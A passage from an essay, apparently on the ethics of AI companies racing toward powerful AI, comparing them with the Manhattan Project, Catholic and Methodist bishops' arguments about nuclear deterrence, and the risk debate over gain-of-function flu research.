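He also takes the problem of self-interest seriously but remains subject to it. He decided to accept shares in the company for now, partly so he could donate some of the money and partly for his own and his family's security, and he promised to keep reconsidering. He thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure to continue.

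## The atomic bomb project, 1939 to 1945

Defenders of AI companies say that someone worse may build the technology if they don't. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, said the same about Nazi Germany. The German threat ended before the bomb was ready, but almost all of them kept working on it.

Their fear was reasonable at the start. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split and release energy, and in 1939 Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. According to Makhijani, who interviewed one of the project's physicists, the European refugees who became central to the work all joined primarily because Germany had first-rate scientists who presumably understood what nuclear fission could do.

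That physicist was the Polish-born Joseph Rotblat. He explained his reasoning in a 1985 passage that Miller (2005) reproduces in *leaving manhatten project*. Rotblat had convinced himself that the Germans would hold back from using a bomb only if the Allies had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany. This net-effect justification depended solely on the possibility that Germany would succeed in building a bomb.

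Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1942, its leaders had concluded that an attempt would probably fail, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts, and they never turned their research into an industrial program. The Allies did not know this, and for about two years they raced to beat Germany to a weapon it was no longer trying to build. They had fragments of intelligence from many sources, and Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to try to build the bomb first. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, ordered an intelligence operation called the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got.

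That does not make it wrong to have started. People can estimate the counterfactual risk only from the evidence they have, and in 1942 the evidence allowed for a German bomb. But anyone whose justification depends on a rival's progress has to keep checking on the rival and act on what they learn. News that Germany had abandoned its bomb spread unevenly. Rotblat learned of it toward the end of 1944, yet in June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in constant apprehension about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. If so, they had worked for months without knowing the fact on which the case for their work depended.

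### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat had doubts before he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In March 1944 Groves remarked over dinner at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviets were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the remark was a disagreeable shock, because he had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory. He also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Once he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it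 was clear that Germany would fail.

Many others had joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat learned their reasons for staying from conversations before and long after he left. Most often, they were curious whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others would have put off the debate until peace returned, because a bomb might end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

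The argument about American lives is serious, but it did not bring these scientists to the project. It defends the bomb by its benefits, as AI companies defend their work by citing cures. Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never thought of using the bomb against Japan, because nobody worried that Japan would build one. Someone whose reason for a dangerous act changes ought to ask again whether the act is permissible, and by Rotblat's account few of his colleagues did.

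They could also have applied the same argument to the Soviet Union instead of Germany, as Groves apparently had. But if the rival can be replaced, the net-effect justification never has to lapse, because some other country might always build the weapon next.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviets. Rotblat refuted it easily, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. Rotblat was the only scientist to leave because of the news about Germany, but he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

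### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck chaired a seven-member committee that included Szilard at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, addressed to the Interim Committee that advised President Truman on the bomb, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the weapon to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They warned that without international control an arms race would follow, and that America's crowded cities would make it especially vulnerable.

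The committee's advice depended on whether such control was achievable. If it was, the government should not drop the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would then distrust any American offer to abolish such weapons. It should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It might then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. If control was not achievable, even a demonstration might be a mistake, since it would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to wait and lengthen its lead. Franck and his colleagues suggested that inspectors could enforce control by rationing uranium ore, or by letting countries mine freely and keeping account of every pound.

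Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Four days later a panel of scientific advisers, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the opposite advice. In a letter reproduced in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), its members wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Yet they also said they had no special competence in political and military problems. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the bomb should be used.

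Szilard then tried to reach President Truman with a petition. The first version, dated July 3 and available as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to attract more support. He and 69 others signed the final version of July 17. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard 1945), they concede that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight. They ask Truman not to use them unless he has published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing the terms, has refused to surrender. Even then, they ask him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

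Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, and that the FBI was already following Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that the lists were probably used for retaliation.

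Franck and Szilard wanted to limit the use of the bomb. Neither asked the government to stop building it, and in his advice for a world without international control, Franck assumed that the work would go on.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

For a time, some of the physicists also feared that a single explosion could kill everyone. At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely," as he told Horgan in an interview quoted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity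 and the End of Earth*.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report known as LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly off with up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy and heat the air by striking other nuclei. Part of this energy passes to electrons, which give it off as x-rays. Air is transparent to these x-rays, so the energy escapes. The reaction can therefore sustain itself only if

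*P*(*T*) > *L*(*T*),

where *P* is the rate at which fusion produces energy at temperature *T*, and *L* is the rate at which radiation carries it away. The physicists called the ratio *L*/*P* the safety factor.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so LA-602 used the most dangerous assumptions, such as that every collision between two nuclei causes a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the safety factor shrank as the air grew hotter. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this and found that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

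The first atomic explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, appeared in August 1946. Bethe maintained that calculations had settled the question before the test.

A popular story that the risk was three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a Sunday supplement in 1959. According to the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer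 Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The figure is also doubtful because the calculation in LA-602 compares two rates of energy, which yields a ratio, not a probability. To get a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. That chance is never zero, and the report has no formula for it.

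### Who could accept the risk

Even if the estimate of three in a million was right, someone had to decide whether that was low enough. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, few by the standards of that war. But a handful of scientists accepted this risk for everyone, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they ever raised it with the civilian authorities. In Germany, by contrast, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run on indefinitely, got no clear answer, and discussed the danger with Hitler. Hitler had no better claim than the scientists to decide for humanity, but Germany's head of government did at least know about the danger.

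Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." If he meant this, fear of a German bomb could not have justified any appreciable risk of extinction, and the Trinity test was permissible only because the risk was negligible. In any case, Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the scientists were no longer taking any remaining risk to forestall a German bomb.

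The project also met none of the three conditions now proposed for AI companies. Secrecy ruled out a public warning. Franck's committee described its members as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware," but the Espionage Act barred them from showing the document to outsiders. The public could read it only in 1946, after officials had censored parts of it. Until Germany's defeat there was a good reason for silence, since the Germans would have learned from a warning that the Allies thought a bomb feasible. After that, officials could still want to keep the secret from Japan and the Soviet Union.

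Franck's plan for international control came closest to lobbying for a joint halt, but it went only to officials. Nobody except Rotblat had committed to stopping if the German threat ended, and his condition bound only him. The time to ask for such a promise was probably 1939, when Szilard and Einstein were trying to interest the government in the bomb and still had some influence over what came of it. By 1945 the army had the weapon and could ignore them. Roosevelt probably would not have agreed, but there is no sign that anyone asked him. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

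### Saunders's rules for AI developers

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of alignment work, drew rules for AI developers from this history in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He imagines himself as a physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and later hears about Hiroshima. He wants rules that would have protected this physicist even if the people around him had misled him or his own judgment had failed.

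One rule would forbid anyone to impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, though ten times might be, and independent reviewers would have to check the case. The company in the earlier example falls far short, since its expected benefit was only 1.25 times the harm (3.75 percentage points against 3).

Saunders also wants the decision made by the broadest legitimate authority available, which should at least include people with no money or power at stake. He would not rely on those who have worked hard to make the system safe either, because they struggle to think critically about what could still go wrong. At OpenAI, he objected that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisory group when deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

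He can imagine accepting the Trinity test on the evidence the physicists had, but thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. In 1945 that would have meant 2.3 million expected deaths. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, above 10 percent, is at least a hundred times higher, although it covers a decade of work by a whole industry rather than a single test.

Saunders wrote that the calculations had ruled out ignition beyond reasonable doubt. A commenter disagreed, saying that Enrico Fermi and others would not have kept checking them until the day of the test if they had been satisfied. If the commenter is right, even Saunders's best example of overwhelming evidence falls a little short of his standard.

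AI developers are much further from meeting this standard. The physicists could calculate whether the air would burn because they understood the forces between nuclei, and Saunders accepts that nobody has a comparable theory of AI. In a race, a developer that waits for such evidence may wait forever while a less careful rival goes ahead. One reader objected that honest developers who insisted on a tenfold margin would hardly ever act. Saunders conceded this for risks of extinction and suggested instead requiring something like a 95 percent chance that the act does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who saw about a 25 percent chance that his work was a horrible mistake, would still fail that test.

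Saunders's rules about racing require much less evidence. A developer should write down in advance what would make it stop, keep checking how close its rivals really are, and try to negotiate even if it expects to fail. It can do all this without a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rotblat had no such estimate when he left Los Alamos, but he had learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. An AI company is unlikely to get such a clear signal because it has several rivals. If one drops out, the company can cite the next as a reason to continue, as Groves cited the Soviets.

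## Nuclear deterrence and the Catholic bishops' conditions

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about when James Franck's committee had expected America to lose its lead. The two countries came to rely on nuclear deterrence. Each kept weapons that could survive a surprise attack and threatened to respond with damage that no government would accept. Deterrence was meant to prevent nuclear war, but it required thousands of weapons ready for use, and a false alarm, an accident or a badly handled crisis could start such a war.

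Defenders of deterrence rely on the net-effect justification, since they hold that nuclear war would be more likely without the threat. They can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can observe how those decades would have gone without the threat. Also, even a policy with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year would have about a two in three chance of avoiding disaster for forty years.

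In the early 1980s, the Catholic bishops of the United States tried to work out when a country could permissibly take this risk. Their answer is one of the most fully argued cases for conditionally permitting a catastrophic risk, and its later history shows what can happen to such permission.

### A threat it would be wrong to carry out

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because its rival might learn the truth through leaks or spies, so it must intend to strike back. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps release enough fallout to end the human race. Retaliation would also punish the leaders who attacked and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but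 Kavka stipulates that the moral reasons against it would be conclusive.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the threat of retaliation there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will attack and kill 100 million people. The threat lowers this chance to 1 percent, but an attack would then bring retaliation that kills another 100 million.

- Expected deaths without the threat: 10% × 100 million = 10 million
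- Expected deaths with the threat: 1% × 200 million = 2 million

Making the threat saves 8 million lives on average. But once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat kills 100 million people and saves nobody. Because retaliation doubles the number of deaths, the threat reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of war by more than half.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, even for intentions that depend on a condition. If I resolve to kill my neighbor the next time he insults me, and he never does, I am nearly as bad as if I had killed him.

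Kavka replies that intentions usually matter only because they lead to acts. A deterrent intention is different because it changes what the rival does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. The nation may have no wish to retaliate. Kavka assumes only that results decide what is right when an enormous harm is at stake, when people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and when the best course carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who believes that killing the innocent is always wrong can accept this, unless they also believe that it is always wrong to intend such killing or to risk it.

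Another difficulty is that a good person can't simply decide to have such an intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. He would first have to corrupt himself by becoming someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka argues that it could be right for him to try. If he is already corrupt in this way, as the governments of the nuclear powers may be, it could even be wrong for him to reform.

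### The bishops' three conditions

In June 1982, John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on a balance of forces "may still be judged morally acceptable" (*Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, 1982). He limited this judgment to conditions at the time, and to deterrence as a step toward progressive disarmament, not an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with it, because it always carried a real danger of explosion. He also quoted Paul VI's warning that each side in a balance of power tries to gain a margin of superiority, for fear of falling behind.

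The American bishops applied this judgment to their own country in the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter on war. They adopted it by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference (1983). After reviewing American strategy, they arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence," which they did not consider an adequate long-term basis for peace. They set three conditions:

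- Deterrence only: a country may keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs. It may not plan to fight a prolonged nuclear war or to "prevail" in one.
- Sufficiency: it may have enough weapons to deter an attack but must not seek superiority.
- Progress toward disarmament: it must judge every new weapon and every change of strategy by whether it makes progressive disarmament more or less likely.

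The bishops used these conditions to judge particular weapons and policies. They opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's retaliatory forces but were themselves easy to destroy, because such missiles seemed useful mainly for striking first. They called for immediate, verifiable agreements between the superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons systems, followed by deep cuts in their arsenals.

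The bishops suggested that the United States take limited steps on its own, short of disarming, for a fixed period and see whether the Soviet Union responded. If it did not, the United States would be free to reverse them. Their precedent was President Kennedy's announcement in 1963 that the United States would forgo further nuclear tests. The next month, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a limited test ban, which became the basis of a treaty.

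This is close to what critics now ask of AI developers. The bishops wanted a joint halt, and they accepted that each side could keep its weapons while it worked for one. On the same terms, a developer could stay in business only to reduce the danger from AI, could build nothing more powerful than this purpose required, and would have to ask whether each new model made a joint halt more likely. The last condition is stricter than a duty to lobby. If a company campaigned sincerely for a halt but released models that drove its rivals to go faster, those models would count against it under the bishops' test.

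### Whether conditions can excuse a murderous intention

The bishops also set limits that were hard to reconcile with any deterrent. They wrote that nobody may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence, and that a country may not destroy enemy cities even after losing its own. American officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops learned that the American war plan included 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone, and officials conceded that a large exchange would kill almost the same number of people as if each side had aimed at the other's cities. The bishops thought that strikes in such heavily populated areas could be disproportionate even if nobody intended the civilian deaths.

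The bishops thus accepted a threat while condemning the most likely ways of carrying it out. Kavka's argument could have explained how both judgments might be right, but the bishops couldn't use it because they held that even intending to kill the innocent is wrong.

The Catholic philosophers Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that consistency required giving up the deterrent. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they argued that the deterrent depends on a threat to destroy cities, that this threat includes an intention to kill innocent people, and that such an intention is wrong whatever it prevents. Grisez had already compared the deterrent, in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982), to a terrorist with a bomb who will kill himself and others unless he gets what he wants. Grisez considers the terrorist morally a murderer even if he hopes that nobody dies.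 Aiming only at military targets would not help, because the threat works partly by making Soviet leaders fear the deaths of millions of civilians.

Grisez allows that a president might secretly have decided never to retaliate, and he thinks this would be to the president's credit. But according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, the three philosophers argue that such a bluff does not escape the objection, because a deterrent needs many people to operate it. The crews of missile submarines must really be willing to fire when ordered, whatever their leaders have privately decided. This is a strong reply to the idea of a harmless bluff, since even a bluffing government must train thousands of people to be willing to kill.

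The reviewer mentions another way out, that the mere existence of the weapons may deter an enemy who can never be sure whether anyone would use them. Grisez replies that this might have helped before the United States adopted its policy, but that the country had since committed itself to an explicit threat.

Grisez also argued against tolerating the deterrent until both sides disarm. In traditional Catholic theology, he writes, a government can tolerate someone else's wrongdoing, for instance when suppressing it would require giving up a good law, but not its own, because it could stop. If he is right that the deterrent is wrong in itself, no conditions, including the bishops', can make it acceptable. Similarly, if someone believes that nobody may ever build a potential doomsday machine, an AI company's warnings and lobbying for a halt give him no reason to change his mind.

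Other opponents of deterrence doubted this argument, including McMahan, who rejects it in *Deterrence and Deontology* although he thinks there are strong moral arguments against the policy. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis lists other reasons why forming the intention might be wrong: it might be too risky, it might be unlikely to work, it might damage relations between the two sides, or there might be better ways to dissuade the enemy. These objections depend on facts, so conditions can partly meet them. For example, a smaller arsenal might be less provocative, and serious negotiations might improve relations.

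### The danger of disarming alone

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez accepted that acting on their conclusion might be disastrous. They expected that if the West gave up its deterrent, the Soviet Union would at best dominate Western countries from outside and at worst rule them as it ruled Poland. They held that this did not affect their argument, because no consequence could justify an intention to kill the innocent.

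Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* argued that even this understated the danger. It claimed that American weapons also restrained the Soviet Union from attacking China, so unilateral disarmament might lead to the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. It also predicted that more countries would build nuclear weapons if the West gave up its arsenal. When its author testified before the bishops' committee in 1982, he asked Bishop Thomas Gumbleton, who favored unilateral disarmament, whether he would change his mind if it probably led to a war between the Soviet Union and China, but Gumbleton did not answer.

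The question is a good one because it removes the assumption that giving up something dangerous makes others safer. But answering it requires a forecast about the Soviet Union, and such forecasts were unreliable. The New York Review's reviewer thought that the three philosophers overstated the likely results of disarmament, because the Soviet Union was in very bad shape socially and economically. He called its collapse a real possibility, though not one to count on. It collapsed in 1991. The disagreement shows how far informed people could differ about the risk of disarming, though the collapse doesn't prove that disarmament would have been safe in 1983.

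Unlike the Catholic bishops, the United Methodist bishops refused to accept deterrence "even as an interim ethic" in their 1986 letter, *In Defense of Creation*, because the unrelenting growth of the arsenals had undermined the moral case for it (Los Angeles Times, 1986). An earlier draft, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops' Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*, described deterrence as having become a "dogmatic license for perpetual hostility." Twelve of the roughly 75 Methodists in Congress objected that the bishops had given too little weight to the Soviet threat.

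The Methodist bishops refused because of what had happened while the policy was in force, whereas Grisez thought the intention wrong from the start. In effect, they judged that deterrence had failed the Catholic bishops' third condition. They withheld the Church's approval but did not call for immediate unilateral disarmament, leaving open how quickly governments had to give up the weapons.

### When a provisional permission expires

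In 1979 Cardinal John Krol, speaking for the American Catholic bishops in support of an arms control treaty, called for negotiations that would eventually phase out nuclear deterrence. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes his warning that if hope of this disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to stop tolerating the possession of nuclear weapons and condemn it along with their use.

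The 1983 letter permitted keeping nuclear weapons on the condition that disarmament made progress, but it set no deadline for that progress and did not say how much would be enough. By contrast, the limited steps of restraint it recommended to the United States would end after a fixed period if the Soviet Union did not respond. The bishops acknowledged that some of their colleagues feared others might use even conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons.

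Three years later, according to Sojourners' *Evangelists Of Shalom*, the bishops set up a committee to examine whether possession was still permissible. In a message published by the Vatican (1988), John Paul II told the United Nations that the balance of terror was a form of security "with a far too high risk level." The bishops evidently still accepted possession in 1993, when they refined their terms by specifying that progressive disarmament must mean a commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons as a concrete policy goal.

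In June 1998 more than 70 Catholic bishops declared that the conditions were no longer met. All of them belonged to a Catholic peace organization, and they gave their reasons in Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998). They summed up the terms of 1983 a little differently, leaving out sufficiency: deterrence had to be temporary, serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, and lead toward disarmament. In their judgment, American policy now failed on all three counts:

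- Deterrence had become permanent. The government was planning to spend about $60 billion over a dozen years on maintaining and developing its weapons, and expected to rely on them until at least 2065.
- The weapons now had other purposes, such as deterring chemical and biological attacks and protecting American interests abroad.
- The United States had no intention of eliminating its arsenal, although it and the former Soviet republics had destroyed some of their weapons.

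Whether the bishops' condition was met depends on how progress is measured. Someone who counted warheads could say that the end of the Cold War had brought the progress the bishops wanted. The signers looked at the government's aims and found no progress toward abolition. Both readings fit the 1983 wording, and only the 1993 clarification clearly supported the signers' reading.

Later popes went further. In 2006 Benedict XVI called continued reliance on nuclear weapons "baneful" and "completely fallacious", according to the Jesuit magazine America. In November 2017 Pope Francis told a Vatican conference that possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them both deserve firm condemnation, and he mentioned the risk of accidental detonation. In Hiroshima in 2019, 37 years after John Paul II's message to the United Nations, Francis called their possession immoral.

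Nobody had settled who would decide when the permission ended. The bishops asked for continual public scrutiny of the government's plans, but their church had no control over the weapons, and the government had never agreed to their terms. When a group of bishops found the conditions unmet, the finding bound neither their own conference nor the Pentagon. An AI company that sets conditions for itself can act on its verdict, but it has a stake in what the verdict is. William Saunders's advice to write down in advance what would make a developer stop addresses only part of this problem. Someone with no stake in the answer must also judge whether those conditions have been met, and the company must have bound itself to obey that judgment.

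It is also unclear what an agent must do once a permission has expired. The bishops who signed the 1998 statement asked the nuclear powers to enter a process leading to complete elimination, which would take years. Kavka's argument that it could be wrong for a corrupt agent to reform suggests why an immediate stop might not be required, because giving up a deterrent suddenly might leave everyone in more danger than giving it up in stages. But if expiry only means that a country must disarm as fast as it safely can, the bishops had already asked for nearly that in 1983. A condition meant to restrain anyone must therefore include a consequence for when it fails, such as a ban on new weapons or a date for the first cuts.

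### Threatened harm and accidental harm

The comparison with AI fails where Grisez's objection is strongest. A government that practices deterrence threatens to kill people on purpose, whereas the catastrophe an AI developer fears would be an accident. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing. A driver who speeds to the hospital with a sick passenger does the first, because he accepts a chance of a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang does the second, because he may become someone who kills on purpose. Developers resemble the driver, so the charge of murderous intent does not apply to them, but they still have to justify endangering everyone else.

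Kavka mentions a social worker who joins a gang to reform it, even though he expects to absorb some of its distorted values. Some people might excuse him because the corruption is a side effect of his work, not the means by which he does good. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer takes a similar risk with his own judgment, though on a smaller scale.

Accidental harm can also be harder to prevent than threatened harm. If deterrence fails, leaders can still decide not to retaliate, and in Kavka's example they ought to. A developer that loses control of an AI system may have no such choice. Nuclear forces can cause accidents too, which is partly why the bishops wanted tighter control over them, but nuclear weapons can deter without being used, whereas AI companies expect to do good by running their systems.

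The condition of sufficiency is also much harder to apply to AI. A submarine fleet that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker remains sufficient even if the enemy doubles its missiles, so the country can stop building while its rival continues. An AI company whose influence depends on staying at the frontier cannot stop without losing that influence, because the frontier moves whenever a rival releases a better model. Even if the company promised never to seek a lead, it would have to match every advance, so a rule of sufficiency would not limit how dangerous its systems became.

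## Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists deliberately make dangerous viruses more dangerous and say that this helps to prevent pandemics. Like the bomb scientists and the nuclear powers, they offer a net-effect justification, but the threat they want to guard against comes from nature. This makes their case simpler in one respect, because their progress does not prompt natural viruses to mutate faster, as it might prompt a rival laboratory or government to speed up its work.

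Gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this work is harmless, but a small part of it makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute over that part began with a bird flu called H5N1. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared that it might acquire that ability.

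In 2011 two teams reported that they had made flu viruses derived from H5N1 that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically altered H5N1, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo combined it with another flu strain.

According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams wanted to find genetic markers of this ability that health authorities could look for in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped the work would help manufacturers prepare vaccines. If either hope was justified, a few risky experiments might lower the total risk of a pandemic.

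### The chance of a laboratory pandemic

Critics replied with a calculation. It multiplies three quantities:

expected deaths = accident rate × chance of spread × deaths in a pandemic

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) gives figures for the first two. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, have about two accidental infections a year for every 1,000 laboratories. In simple models, one accidental flu infection has a 5 to 60 percent chance of causing an outbreak.

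- Lower estimate: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year
- Higher estimate: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, estimated in 2014 that each laboratory-year of such work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, and would therefore cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. The lower figure combines the lower probability with a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and the higher figure combines the higher probability with one that kills 1.4 billion. The probabilities differ only tenfold, so most of the 700-fold range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be. A strain that spread well among people might be much milder than the H5N1 they catch from birds.

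Small annual risks also add up. Lipsitch and Galvani calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one infection. If one in ten such infections spread widely, the program would have about a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that average accident rates did not apply to it, because it had extra physical barriers, vaccinated its staff and could treat and isolate anyone exposed. He therefore multiplied the chance of an accident by the chance that each further safeguard would fail.

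This is a fair objection to using an average, but multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there are five safeguards, each of which fails once in a hundred times. If their failures are unrelated, all five will fail together once in 10 billion times. But if there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of a mistake that gets around all five, the total risk is about one in 100,000. One such mistake came to light in 2014, when American government laboratories disclosed that someone had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1. Precautions suited to the mild virus would not have been enough for H5N1.

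Lipsitch and Galvani note that the H1N1 flu strain that circulated worldwide from 1977 to 2009 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident. This is hard to reconcile with odds of one in billions for laboratories in general, though Fouchier claimed those odds only for his own laboratory.

Both estimates cover only the risk the research adds. To know whether it lowers the total risk, we also need to know how much natural risk it removes. Suppose a program has a 2 percent chance of causing a pandemic over ten years, and the chance of an equally bad natural pandemic is 20 percent. The program lowers the total risk only if it prevents more than one in ten natural pandemics. If the natural chance is only 1 percent, the program raises the total risk even if it prevents every natural pandemic.

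### Whether safer research would do

Lipsitch and Galvani doubted that the experiments would prevent even one in ten. Between 2008 and 2013, governments reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu, affecting over 5 million birds. In that time, researchers deposited only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in the main American database, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. A list of warning signs is of little use if the sequences arrive that late. The list might also mislead, because the same genetic change can have different effects in different strains.

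They also did not expect governments to act on such a warning. Another bird flu, H7N9, was already infecting people in China and could spread through the air between ferrets. This was much stronger evidence of danger than a resemblance to a laboratory virus, yet most of China's live bird markets stayed open. Vaccine developers said they had produced many vaccines without understanding in detail how the disease spreads.

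Lipsitch and Galvani base their ethical argument on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment's humanitarian importance justify its risk and that its results be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study." Lipsitch and Galvani apply these requirements to experiments that endanger people outside the laboratory, who have not volunteered. They propose safer methods, such as computer models, comparisons of existing viruses, and tests on single proteins or on viruses that cannot reproduce. They admit that fully understanding transmission will eventually require whole viruses, but suggest starting with seasonal strains, against which people already have some immunity.

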